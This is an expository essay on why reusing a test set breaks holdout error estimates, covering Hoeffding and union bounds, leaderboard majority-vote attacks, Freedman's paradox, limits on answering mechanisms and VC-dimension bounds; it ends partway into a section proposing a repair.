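# Why uniform-convergence bounds do not protect reused test sets, and what the holdout method is for

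## Test sets, true error and the independence assumption

A test set is a collection of labelled examples that the developers of a machine-learning model keep out of training and use afterwards to estimate how often the model will be wrong on new data. Setting examples aside in this way is called the holdout method, and most published comparisons of models rely on it. The statistical argument for the method requires that whoever chooses the model does so without knowledge of the test set, a condition rarely met in practice. Uniform-convergence bounds, another family of guarantees from learning theory, hold for every model in a set at once. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) considers whether these bounds make the condition unnecessary and rejects the idea, for reasons that depend on what the holdout method is for.

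Developers often reuse popular test sets. CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, has a test set of 10,000 images. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, more than 15,000 papers report results on it, not counting the many evaluations behind each paper. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes adjusting a model's settings directly on the test set as common practice. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that the main justification for a new algorithm is usually that it beats the best earlier score on some benchmark.

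Suppose developers have scored thousands of models on one test set, and the best model misclassifies 1% of the images. Its error rate on new images may be close to 1%, or the low score may be partly due to luck with those particular images or to years of adjustment to them. This difference can change which model ranks first. In deliberate attacks on language-model benchmarks, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) counted "false winners", models that rank first on the reused test data but not on held-out data.

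### Two kinds of error

Suppose a developer has 60,000 photographs of mushrooms, each labeled edible or poisonous. The developer splits them at random into a training set of 50,000 and a test set of 10,000, then runs a learning program on the training set. The program produces a model f that takes a photograph and returns a label. f mislabels 500 of the training photographs and 620 of the test photographs.

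The empirical risk of a model is its average error on a given finite data set, so f has an empirical risk of 1.0% on the training set and 6.2% on the test set. Its population risk, or true error, is its expected error on fresh data from the distribution that produced the test set: here, the share of mistakes it would make over an endless supply of further photographs from the same source. For a data set S of n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and a loss that is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer,

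R_S[f] = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

R[f] = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

where E stands for the average over the whole distribution. The generalisation gap is the difference R[f] − R_S[f]. If the true error of the mushroom model is 6.0%, the gap is 5.0 percentage points on the training set and −0.2 points on the test set. A positive gap means that the model looks better on the data set than it is.

Nobody can observe R[f] directly, so a developer can only estimate it. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares it to the average height of a large population, which nobody can observe without measuring everyone. How useful a test set is depends on how good the estimate is.

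### One model and a fresh test set

Suppose the developer finishes f before anyone draws the test photographs. Write 1 for each photograph that f gets wrong and 0 for each that it gets right. Every photograph is then like the toss of a biased coin that lands on 1 with probability R[f], and the test error is the average of n such tosses. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits the chance that this average strays from its expected value by t or more:

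P(|R_S[f] − R[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

The proof shows where independence is needed. We add up the amounts by which the tosses exceed R[f], multiply the sum by a positive number s and take the exponential. If the average is too high by at least t, this exponential is at least exp(snt), so the chance of such an error is at most the expected value of the exponential divided by exp(snt). Because the tosses are independent, the expected value is a product of n factors, one for each photograph. Each toss lies between 0 and 1 and has mean R[f], so by a standard lemma each factor is at most exp(s²/8). The whole bound is then exp(ns²/8 − snt), which is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction, which gives the factor of 2 in front.

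This argument relies on two assumptions. The photographs must be independent of one another for the expected value to split into a product. The model must also be independent of the photographs, because otherwise the tosses may not have mean R[f]. For example, a model that stores the test photographs with their labels and guesses on everything else has zero test error on every draw, however high its true error.

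Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the permitted probability that the bound fails, and solving for t gives the usual interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true error. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 this is about ±1.4 percentage points, so the mushroom model's 6.2% comes with a range of 4.8% to 7.6%. The width shrinks with the square root of n, and a developer who wants to halve it needs four times as many test examples.

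Hoeffding's interval is usually wider than necessary because it holds for any error rate, including 50%, where sampling variance is greatest. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) notes that an exact calculation for 10,000 examples gives at most ±1 percentage point at 95% confidence. Near an error rate of 6%, the interval is closer to ±0.5 points. Even so, the sampling error is not small compared with the differences researchers care about. *Dive into Deep Learning* remarks that thousands of papers a year treat improvements of one point or less on test sets of about this size as important.

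### Several models chosen in advance

Now let the developer prepare k models, close the list, and only then draw the test set. Each score has its own chance of being misleading, and these chances add up. With 20 models and a 5% chance of failure for each, the sum is 100%, which leaves no guarantee that all 20 scores are sound. The remedy is to demand more of each one. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so if each model's interval fails with probability at most δ/k, then all k intervals hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Replacing δ by δ/k in the earlier formula gives

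√(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

The interval widens slowly as the number of models grows, because its width depends on that number only through a logarithm. With n and δ as before, the interval widens from ±1.4 points to about ±2.3 for 1,000 models and about ±3.0 for a million. The union bound holds whether or not the models' failures are related, so it still applies when similar models tend to fail on the same photographs.

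The formula already accounts for choosing the model with the best score. If 1,000 models all have a true error of 50% and make unrelated mistakes, the luckiest will show a test error of about 48.4% on 10,000 examples. This is 1.6 points below its true error, which is within the 2.3 points that the formula allows. Because the interval holds for all the models at once, it also holds for whichever one the developer picks afterwards. If the 15,000 CIFAR-10 papers had each contributed one model, and all of these models had been fixed before anyone collected the test images, the best score would be accurate to about 2.6 points.

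Both formulas depend only on n, k and δ, not on the size or design of the model. A rule with two parameters and a neural network with a trillion get the same interval from the same test set, whatever data they were trained on and whether or not anyone understands why they work. As Hardt and Recht put it, "anything goes" in training. The protection comes entirely from choosing the models before using the test data.

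### Adaptive reuse

Real projects seldom keep to that order. Dive into Deep Learning describes a developer who evaluates a model, f₁, on a test set of the right size for one model, then builds a second model, f₂, and has no fresh test set for it. The union bound can handle two models fixed in advance, but the developer chose f₂ after seeing f₁'s score on the old test set. Putting k = 2 into the formula does not correct for this, because k would have to count every model the developer might have built in response to some possible score of f₁, as well as the one actually built.

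Adaptive reuse means scoring a sequence of models on one test set when later models depend on earlier scores. Adaptive overfitting is a generalisation gap on the test set caused by adaptive reuse. The analyst is whoever or whatever chooses the models, which can be a person, a team, a research community whose members read each other's results, or a program. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies automated research agents in this role.

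A single test score can make the second model depend on the test data, even if the analyst never looks at a test photograph. Suppose the mushroom labels are random, with edible and poisonous equally likely, and unrelated to the pictures. Every model then has a true error of exactly 50%. The analyst scores f₁ on a test set of 100 photographs. If f₁ is wrong on more than half of them, the analyst defines f₂ as the model that always gives the opposite answer to f₁; otherwise f₂ is the same as f₁. The test error of f₂ is never above 50% and averages about 46% over many draws of the test set, but its error on new photographs is still 50%.

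The coin-toss argument fails here because the choice of f₂ depends on the same test set that scores it. For either possible version of f₂, fixed beforehand, the tosses have mean 50%. But the analyst picks the opposite of f₁ only when the opposite happens to do well on the test set drawn, and keeps f₁ only when f₁ does. Using one score this way introduces little bias when the test set is large (with 10,000 photographs, f₂ would average 49.6%), but the bias grows as the analyst collects and combines more scores.

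*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the general problem as a sequence of analyses on one data set, each of which takes the results of earlier ones as input. Each analysis may have a valid guarantee for any fixed input, but that guarantee does not cover inputs computed from the same data. The paper's examples are tuning hyperparameters (the settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer picks before training), deciding when to stop training, selecting features, and entering a competition that scores many submissions on one holdout set. The paper distinguishes these cases from ordinary multiple testing, where the correction is easy because the analyst knows the full list of models beforehand and the list is independent of the holdout set.

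Two other problems can make a test score misleading, and discussions of "overfitting to the benchmark" often don't distinguish them from adaptive reuse. Contamination occurs when test items appear in the training data, a growing risk now that developers train models on huge web crawls whose contents they can't be sure of. Distribution shift occurs when the test set comes from a different source than the new data on which people later use or re-evaluate the model.

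To compare an old benchmark with a newly collected test set, Recht and colleagues divide the difference in a model's error into three parts: the gap between the old test error and the true error, the change in true error from the old distribution to the new one, and the sampling error on the new set. Adaptive reuse affects only the first part. Distribution shift affects only the second, so it can make a model do much worse on new data even without adaptive overfitting.

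### Early train-test splits

The first machine-learning benchmark dates from 1959, when Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs built a scanner and used it to record 1,800 handwritten characters, the 26 capital letters and 10 digits from each of 50 writers. Highleyman mailed the punch cards to Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs. Bledsoe trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other 10, which Hardt and Recht think may be the first use of a train-test split. His error rate was about 60%. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation later got 41.7% on the same split. Ten writers make 360 test characters, for which Hoeffding's interval is about ±7 points. Even that is too narrow, because 36 characters in one person's handwriting are not independent draws.

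Highleyman (1962) gave the holdout method its first formal study in *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*. The paper treats designing a recognition machine and testing it as "two distinct and consecutive processes" that use different samples, and examines how well the share of misrecognised test patterns estimates the machine's true error rate. Highleyman calculated confidence intervals for others' published results, and also concluded that testing should never get a smaller share of the data than design. Later benchmarks did not follow this rule. CIFAR-10, for example, has five training images for every test image.

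When a classifier is designed first and tested afterwards, the test results cannot influence the design. In their 1973 textbook, Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who had run extensive experiments on Highleyman's characters at the Stanford Research Institute, warned that in practice test results did influence design. They called the older mistake of scoring a classifier on the data used to build it "testing on the training data". A less obvious problem, "training on the testing data", came from long series of refinements guided by repeated tests on the same data. They wrote that it "often escapes attention until new test samples are obtained". In the 2017 edition of their textbook, Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman still recommended keeping the test set in a "vault" until the very end, although machine-learning researchers had by then put their test sets on the internet for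 anyone to use.

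## How adaptive reuse breaks the test-set estimate

An analyst can create a large bias even on a test set of 10,000 photographs by combining many scores, without seeing any of the photographs. The standard demonstration comes from *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper about the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions.

### A majority vote of random guesses

The analyst writes k programs that guess. Each one turns the pixels of a photograph into a number by an arbitrary rule, then returns "edible" if the number is even and "poisonous" if it is odd. A program always gives the same answer for the same photograph, but the answer is unrelated to whether the mushroom is edible. The analyst scores all k programs on the test set and keeps those that are right more than half the time. The final model, f, runs every kept program on a photograph and returns the majority answer.

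On new photographs f is right 50% of the time, because the kept programs did well on the test photographs by luck and their answers on other photographs are fresh guesses. On the test set f does better than 50%, by an amount we can estimate with a short calculation.

The number of test photographs that one program gets right behaves like the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. Its test accuracy therefore averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or half a percentage point for n = 10,000. About half the programs land above 50%. In a normal distribution the upper half averages √(2/π) standard deviations above the mean, so the kept programs have an average test accuracy of

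1/2 + 1/√(2πn)

which is 50.4% here. Now take a single test photograph. About k/2 kept programs vote on it, and each is right with that probability. If k = 1,000, there are 500 votes, of which 252 are right on average, two more than half. The number of correct votes has a standard deviation of √(k/2)/2, or about 11. In general the average lead over a tie is (k/2)/√(2πn) votes, and dividing this by the standard deviation gives √(k/(πn)). The majority is right whenever the count ends up above half, so the test accuracy of f is about

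Φ(√(k/(πn)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With n = 10,000 this comes to 57% for k = 1,000 and 71% for k = 10,000. With 100,000 programs it would be 96%, and f would still be guessing on every new photograph.

The formula is approximate because it replaces coin-toss counts with normal curves, treats the number of kept programs as exactly k/2 and ignores ties. These simplifications matter little once k is in the hundreds. The formula also relies on the votes on a photograph being independent, which is exactly true for any given test labels, because each program is a separate random draw and whether the analyst keeps it depends only on its own score.

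Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The analyst did not need to know which labels these were. The final vote scored far better than chance on those 4,000 but stayed close to 50% on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores did little to stop the attack, because it still works when each score is off by as much as 1/√n, about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle, the company whose scoring system they simulated, rounded to five decimal places.

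A plain majority vote ignores some of the information in the scores. It discards programs that scored below 50%, although reversing their answers would give scores above 50%, and it counts a program at 50.1% as much as one at 52%. In *Adaptive Data Analysis*, a set of course slides, Smith and Ullman (2025) instead weight each program's vote by its score minus 50%, so a program that scored below 50% counts as a vote for the opposite answer. The same kind of calculation then gives a test-set score of about Φ(√(k/n)), which for n = 10,000 is 62% when k = 1,000 and 84% when k = 10,000. For n = 1,000 and k = 100, the slides give an overestimate of about 10 points, while this approximation gives 12.

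Only the last model in either attack depends on the test set. The analyst could have fixed all k guessing programs before anyone drew the photographs, so the union bound from the previous section covers all their scores. With 1,000 programs, all the scores are probably within 2.3 points of the truth. The bound does not cover the vote built from the programs, whose score is about 7 points off, or 12 with weights. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, point out that such an attack is adaptive only in this weak sense and that it closely resembles boosting, a common technique that combines many weak models into a strong one. An honest analyst who tries many variants, keeps the ones that help and averages them does something similar.

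Honest analysts usually start from a model that already works, which makes the effective n smaller. Feldman and colleagues suggest reading n as the number of test examples that remain hard after the analyst has used all other knowledge. Suppose the mushroom model, which makes 620 test errors, is confident about 9,000 of the test photographs and does no better than chance on the other 1,000, where it makes 500 of its errors. The analyst keeps the confident answers and uses the random programs' vote for the rest. Only the 1,000 hard photographs can now change the overall score, so n is effectively 1,000, and 1,000 programs are enough to reach about 71% accuracy on them. The test error falls from 6.2% to about 4.1%, while the true error does not change.

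Feldman and colleagues tried attacks of this kind on ImageNet, an image benchmark with 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes. They proved that the number of scores needed for a given gap grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, so having many classes gives a test set some protection. Their best attack got around part of this protection by using an existing model to narrow each image down to its most likely labels, and it gained about 3 points from 5,000 scores.

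### The rate at which the gap grows

For small k, the formula for the plain vote is close to 1/2 + 0.23·√(k/n). Hardt and Recht state more generally that, for sufficiently large k up to n, some adaptive way of choosing models produces a generalisation gap of at least a constant times √(k/n) with probability at least 1/3. For k models fixed in advance, the gap is at most a constant times √(log k / n).

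Scoring a thousand times as many models at the same accuracy requires only a modestly larger test set if the models are fixed in advance, but may require one a thousand times as large under adaptive reuse. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) compares this with the textbook advice to collect fresh data for every analysis that depends on earlier ones. Following that advice also takes an amount of data proportional to the number of analyses. In the worst case, then, reusing one test set and reporting exact scores takes as much data, up to constant factors, as collecting a new test set for each model.

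### Freedman's paradox

Statisticians had seen this effect in ordinary regression long before machine-learning benchmarks became popular. In 1983 David Freedman published a simulation of a routine procedure in which an analyst fits an equation with many candidate predictors, drops those that look irrelevant and refits it on the same data. Each of Freedman's data sets had 100 rows and 51 columns of independent random numbers. One column was the response and the other 50 were predictors, so no predictor had any relation to the response.

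Freedman repeated the simulation ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, a blog post with code, repeated it 1,000 times. The first regression, on all 50 predictors, had an average R² (the share of the response's variation it accounts for) of 0.50, which is what chance alone produces with half as many predictors as rows. The analysis was still sound at this stage, because the F-test, which checks whether the predictors jointly explain more than chance would, allows for this. Its statistic averaged 1.05, where noise gives roughly 1, and its p-value averaged 0.50.

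Alexej then kept only the predictors that were significant at the 25% level, which about 12 or 13 of 50 noise predictors pass by chance, and fitted the regression again. R² fell to 0.31, but a dozen noise predictors picked beforehand would have averaged only about 0.13. The F statistic rose to 3.28 and the average p-value dropped to 0.011, well below the conventional 5% threshold. The F-test corrects for the number of predictors in the final equation, but not for the analyst having chosen them from 50.

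Confidence intervals fail in the same way. In *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009) simulated a smaller version with 40 rows and 20 noise predictors. They used stepwise selection, which adds and removes predictors one at a time according to their significance. The 95% confidence intervals for the selected predictors contained the true coefficient 41.9% of the time. With a stricter threshold of 5% for entry and removal, coverage fell to zero, because every true coefficient was zero and a predictor could stay in the equation only if its interval excluded zero.

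Selection also inflates estimates of real but weak effects. When Lukacs and colleagues gave one predictor a true coefficient of 0.05, its average estimate in the equations that included it was 0.168, more than three times the true value. The average was too high because the selection procedure included the predictor mainly when chance had exaggerated its effect.

Freedman concluded that uncritical use of standard methods leads to "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power". *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, treats the paradox as a case of adaptive analysis, although statisticians do not usually describe it that way. Much as in the majority vote, a screening step selects whatever happens to fit the sample, and a second step combines the selections and evaluates them on the same sample. Freedman's procedure has only one adaptive step. Because its screening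 rule is known exactly, statisticians can derive corrected significance tests for it, at least when the predictors are uncorrelated. There is no such rule to correct for when an analyst may respond to a score in any way.

### The tree of possible choices

We can still bound the damage, even for an unrestricted analyst. The models the analyst would have built after other scores are huge in number but finite, so we can include them in the union bound.

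A model can make between 0 and n mistakes on n test examples, so its score has n + 1 possible values. The analyst chooses the first model, f₁, before seeing any score. The score of f₁ then determines which of at most n + 1 second models the analyst builds, and each of these leads to at most n + 1 third models. The possibilities form a tree with f₁ at the root and a branch for every possible score. If the analyst tests k models in sequence, the tree contains at most (n + 1)^k possible models.

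The tree depends on how the analyst would respond to each possible score, not on the scores the test set actually produces, so in principle someone who knew the analyst perfectly could write down the whole tree before anyone drew the test data. All the models in it are therefore fixed in advance, as the union bound requires, and they include the k models the analyst ends up building, whichever path the analyst takes. If the analyst tosses coins or picks up ideas from new papers, we can hold those influences fixed and build a tree for each version of them, provided that they carry no information about the test set.

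Putting (n + 1)^k in place of k in the union bound gives a maximum gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, of

√((k · ln(n + 1) + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

The logarithm turns the exponent k into a factor, so the bound now grows with the square root of k. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is about 7 points at k = 10 and 22 points at k = 100. It passes 50 points near k = 540. Beyond that, even a model with no test errors might be no better than a coin toss on new photographs. Near k = 2,170, the bound passes 100 points and becomes vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out.

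The table compares this bound with the earlier results for n = 10,000. The "fixed in advance" and "tree" columns give the largest gap, in percentage points, that each bound allows with 95% probability. The two vote columns give the approximate gap that each attack produces.

| Models scored (k) | Fixed in advance: bound | Plain majority vote | Score-weighted vote | Any analyst: tree bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
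| 100 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 12 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 21 | 34 | over 100 |

The tree bound is far above what the votes achieve. Much of the gap comes from the factor ln(n + 1), which is about 9 here. No proof can remove this factor in general, because some analysts do much better than a vote. Competition hosts often publish the test inputs and withhold only the labels. An analyst who has the inputs can submit any list of answers, then change one answer and submit again. If the score goes up, the new answer is right, and if it goes down, the old one was. After repeating this for every answer, which takes n + 1 submissions in total, the analyst knows every label and can submit a model that gets a perfect test score without having learned anything about mushrooms.

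Changing one answer at a time is slow, since each score could provide far more than one bit of information. Feldman and colleagues connect the problem to an old puzzle about identifying counterfeit coins with a spring scale. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1963 that, with two possible labels, on the order of n/log n measurements are enough to recover all n labels, and Nader Bshouty later found an efficient method. When k is of that order, the tree bound is also a constant, so the bound and this attack agree up to constant factors.

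The tree argument covers every possible analyst, including those who set out to cheat, so it doesn't predict how much an ordinary research community will overfit. Studies of popular benchmarks have found much less overfitting than the bound allows. The tree branches at each answer according to which of the n + 1 possible scores the analyst receives. Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard mechanism, the Ladder, that reduces the number of branches by giving the analyst less information in each answer.

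### Limits on any answering mechanism

The holder of a test set does not have to report exact scores. The holder could round them, add random noise, or give answers that depend on everything asked before. Computer scientists call any such procedure a mechanism, and have asked how many adaptive questions the best possible mechanism could answer.

Researchers usually study adaptive reuse with statistical queries, which ask how often some yes-or-no property holds in the whole distribution, such as how often a model is wrong. An algorithm that has only n examples from the distribution must answer every query to within a small fixed error. If the analyst fixes the queries in advance, plain averages over the sample can answer a number close to exponential in n. If the analyst adapts each query to earlier answers, plain averages can fail after a number proportional to n. Dwork and colleagues showed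 in *Preserving Statistical Validity* that adding suitable noise to the averages raises this number to roughly n². They also gave an algorithm that can answer nearly exponentially many adaptive queries, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes in the data, so it is impractical for most purposes.

This left open whether an efficient mechanism could accurately answer far more than n² adaptive questions. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no efficient mechanism can accurately answer slightly more than n³. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to a constant times n², which matches the noise-adding mechanism up to logarithmic factors.

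Both proofs describe an analyst who uses the answers to work out which examples the mechanism holds. The technique comes from a method for catching film pirates. A distributor puts a different pattern of watermarks in each customer's copy, and a group of pirates mixes several copies to avoid being traced. A fingerprinting code is a set of patterns designed so that the distributor can still trace the mixed copy to at least one of the pirates.

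In the proofs, the possible data points correspond to the customers, and the examples in the mechanism's sample correspond to the pirates. Each question assigns a yes or no to every possible data point, as a watermark would. The analyst encrypts these values so that the mechanism can read them only for the examples it holds, and it therefore has to base its answers on its sample. After enough answers, the analyst can identify an example in the sample. Later questions leave that example out, so the mechanism has one fewer example it can use.

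Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about n² questions to identify each example and repeats the process for nearly all n of them, for a total of about n³. Steinke and Ullman use a code designed for continuing broadcasts, where the distributor can cut off each pirate once caught and keep watching the others. This code finds the whole group with on the order of n² questions in total. Once the analyst knows nearly the entire sample, they can easily find a question whose answer on the sample differs from its answer on the distribution, and the mechanism answers it wrongly.

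These results assume that the mechanism is efficient, meaning that its running time grows at most polynomially with n and with d, the number of yes-or-no attributes that describe an example. They also assume, as cryptographers widely do, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Hardt and Ullman need this second assumption only for mechanisms that might exploit how a question treats data points outside the sample. Their proof requires no cryptography for a mechanism whose answers depend only on its own examples, as plain averages do.

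There must also be far more possible examples than the mechanism could sample, so 2^d has to grow faster than any polynomial in n. If n were much larger than 2^d, the sample would contain nearly every kind of example in about the right proportion, and the mechanism could answer any question from it. Image benchmarks easily have enough attributes. A CIFAR-10 image, for instance, takes 24,576 bits.

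Steinke and Ullman prove that with still more attributes, when d is on the order of n², the limit holds even for mechanisms with unlimited computing time. For 10,000 test examples, that is roughly 100 million attributes, far more than a small image has. The medical genetics studies that Hardt and Ullman mention come closer, comparing hundreds of patients at millions of positions in the genome.

The analyst in these proofs also knows the true distribution, which the mechanism has no access to. Such an analyst would have no practical reason to use a test set. The proofs therefore rule out a guarantee that protects every possible analyst, but they leave room for mechanisms with weaker guarantees. Blum and Hardt's Ladder avoids the limit because it has to be accurate only about the best model so far.

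For a test set of 10,000 examples, n² is 100 million questions, but the theorems don't specify the constants, so the threshold for a given accuracy could be much lower. Exact scores can become unreliable much sooner, after around 10,000 questions with the votes and fewer if the analyst has the test inputs.

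## What a uniform-convergence bound guarantees and when it covers reuse

In the attacks and limits so far, the analyst can submit any model. Suppose instead that the analyst agrees, before anyone draws the test set, to submit only models from a limited class. If a uniform-convergence bound holds for that class, whoever holds the test set can report exact scores as often as the analyst likes, or even publish the labels.

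### One model at a time, or all at once

A hypothesis class H is a set of models that someone fixes without looking at the sample to which the bound will apply. Here that sample is the test set. Two guarantees for H sound alike:

For every f in H: P(|R_S[f] − R[f]| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

P(for every f in H: |R_S[f] − R[f]| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

A uniform-convergence bound guarantees that all the models' scores are probably close to their true errors at once, while a bound for a single model guarantees only that each score, taken separately, is probably close.

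For any class of models, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, each model's score is within 1.4 points of its true error on at least 95% of possible test sets. But the remaining 5% can be different for each model, and in a large class these exceptions can together include every possible test set. The extreme case is the class of all functions from photographs to labels. For any 10,000 test photographs, this class contains a function that labels those photographs correctly and all others incorrectly. Its test error is zero and its true error is close to 100%.

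Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call a sample ε-representative if every model in a class H has an empirical risk within ε of its population risk. H has the uniform convergence property if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size at or above which a random sample is ε-representative with probability at least 1 − δ. "Uniform" means that the same sample size works for every model in H and every distribution the data might come from.

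Adaptive choice does no harm here because ε-representativeness is a property of the test set alone. The random draw of photographs determines whether the test set has this property, before the analyst receives any score. If the test set is ε-representative, no model in H has a misleading score, so the analyst cannot find one by any method, including reading the labels. If it is not, an adaptive analyst may well find the models with misleading scores, but the probability of drawing such a test set is at most δ, however many models the analyst scores.

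The guarantee also applies when the analyst picks the model in H with the lowest test error. That model's true error is at most ε above its test error. Its test error is no higher than that of the best model in H, the one with the lowest true error, and the best model's test error is at most ε above its true error. The chosen model's true error is therefore at most 2ε above the best model's.

For a finite class H, the earlier formula for k models fixed in advance gives the ε of the second guarantee if k is replaced by |H|, the number of models in the class. Unlike k, |H| counts every model the analyst might submit, not only those actually scored. ε is therefore the same whether the analyst submits three members of H or scores each of them a hundred times.

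The bound for 1,000 guessing programs did not cover their majority vote, but an analyst who plans to submit a vote can declare every possible vote in advance. Each vote corresponds to a choice of which programs to keep, so there are fewer than 2^1,000 of them, and the formula gives ε of about 19 points for n = 10,000. The vote's gain of 7 points is within this bound, which is also much smaller than the tree bound.

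### Shattering and VC dimension

We can't count the models in a class that has a continuous setting, such as a cut-off that can be any real number. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a shortcut, which is to count only the models a computer can store. If each number takes 64 bits, a class with one setting has at most 2^64 models, and for n = 10,000 the formula gives ±4.9 points. With 32-bit numbers it would give ±3.6 points, although the models would be practically the same.

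VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970, applies to classes of models that choose between two labels. It depends on the labels the models assign, not on how a computer stores the models. A class shatters a set of m points if, for each of the 2^m ways to label them, it contains a model that produces that labeling. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size. To show that the dimension is exactly d, we have to find one set of d points that the class shatters and prove that it shatters no set of d + 1 points.

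Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1. A threshold classifier labels a number "poisonous" if it is at or above a cut-off, and "edible" otherwise. We can give a single point either label by placing the cut-off on either side of it. But with two points, no cut-off labels the smaller one poisonous and the larger one edible.

A linear classifier in p dimensions labels a point according to whether a weighted sum of its p inputs, plus a constant, is positive. In two dimensions, the boundary between the labels is a straight line. Such lines shatter any three points that form a triangle, but they cannot shatter any set of four points. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates the ends of one diagonal from the ends of the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on a line between two of them, no line separates it from the points around it. The VC dimension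 is therefore 3 in two dimensions, and in p dimensions it is p + 1.

That equals the number of weights plus the constant, but Boots, in the lecture slides *Learning Theory*, calls the near match between VC dimension and number of parameters a coincidence. The standard counterexample is a family of sine waves with one parameter, θ, which labels a number x "edible" if sin(θx) is positive and "poisonous" otherwise. To label the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 poisonous, edible and poisonous, we can set θ = 1011π. Multiplying θ by the three points gives 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. The sine of such a number is negative when the whole number before the decimal point is odd and positive when it is even, and here those whole numbers are 101, 10 and 1.

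Each data point shifts the decimal point so that a different digit of 1011 falls just before it. If that digit is 1, the label is poisonous, and if it is 0, the label is edible. The final 1 only keeps the sine from being exactly zero. With a longer string of digits, θ can encode any labeling of any number of such points, so the family has infinite VC dimension. This requires unlimited precision. If a computer stores θ in 64 bits, the family has at most 2^64 members and cannot shatter more than 64 points.

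### The bound and its proof

If H has VC dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model in H has a test error within a constant times

√((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

of its true error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also give a lower bound of the same form, so only the constant could improve in a guarantee that has to hold for every distribution. A version with explicit constants, which Boots attributes to Vapnik, limits how far the true error can exceed the error on the sample:

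√((d · (ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n)

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 3.9 percentage points at d = 1, 9.5 at d = 10, 25 at d = 100 and 63 at d = 1,000. A little above d = 3,700, it exceeds 100 points and becomes vacuous. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so even a linear classifier on raw pixels has VC dimension 3,073, and the bound is 94 points.

To apply the union bound to an infinite class, the proof uses the fact that many models produce the same labels on any finite set of photographs. The growth function τ(m) is the largest number of different label patterns that H can produce on m points. For thresholds it is m + 1, because the cut-off can fall below all the points, above all of them, or in one of the m − 1 gaps between them. For a class that shatters m points, it is 2^m.

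A result usually called Sauer's lemma bounds the growth function τ(m) in terms of the VC dimension d. The number of patterns that H produces on m points is at most the number of subsets of those points that H shatters, counting the empty subset. Since H shatters no subset with more than d points, τ(m) is at most the number of subsets of size d or less, which is at most (em/d)^d once m exceeds d + 1. The growth function therefore doubles with each extra point up to m = d, but after that it grows only like a power of m. For example, linear classifiers with nine inputs, for which d = 10, can produce at most about 10^37 patterns on 20,000 points, out of roughly 10^6,020 possible patterns.

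Two models that agree on every test photograph can still have different true errors, so counting the patterns on the test set is not enough. The proof therefore uses a hypothetical second test set of n fresh examples. If a model's test error is far from its true error, its test error is probably also far from its error on the second set, so it is enough to compare errors on the two sets. This comparison involves only 2n photographs, on which H can produce at most τ(2n) patterns.

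Next, we pair each example in the first set with one in the second and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. All 2n examples come independently from one distribution, so swapping leaves every probability unchanged. For a single pattern, the difference between the two error rates is an average of n independent terms with mean zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a large difference shrinks exponentially with n. The union bound over τ(2n) patterns gives a gap of order √(ln τ(2n)/n), and Sauer's lemma turns this into roughly √(d · ln(n/d)/n). A more careful argument removes the logarithm.

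No such guarantee is possible for a class with infinite VC dimension. Such a class shatters some set of a million points. If the data are drawn uniformly from those points, then for any test set of 10,000 examples the class contains a model that is right on every test example and wrong on at least 99% of the million points. The same construction works for any other test set size n, given a large enough set of points, so no sample size is sufficient. For two-label problems, a class therefore has the uniform convergence property exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

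### The proposed repair

Textbooks mostly apply these bounds to the training set, where they limit how far a learning program can overfit while it searches H for the best fit. But the proof works for any sample that is independent of H, including a test set. As Dive into Deep Learning remarks, if every model's empirical error is close to its true error, "we are free to choose the model that performs best". This suggests a way to make reused test sets trustworthy:

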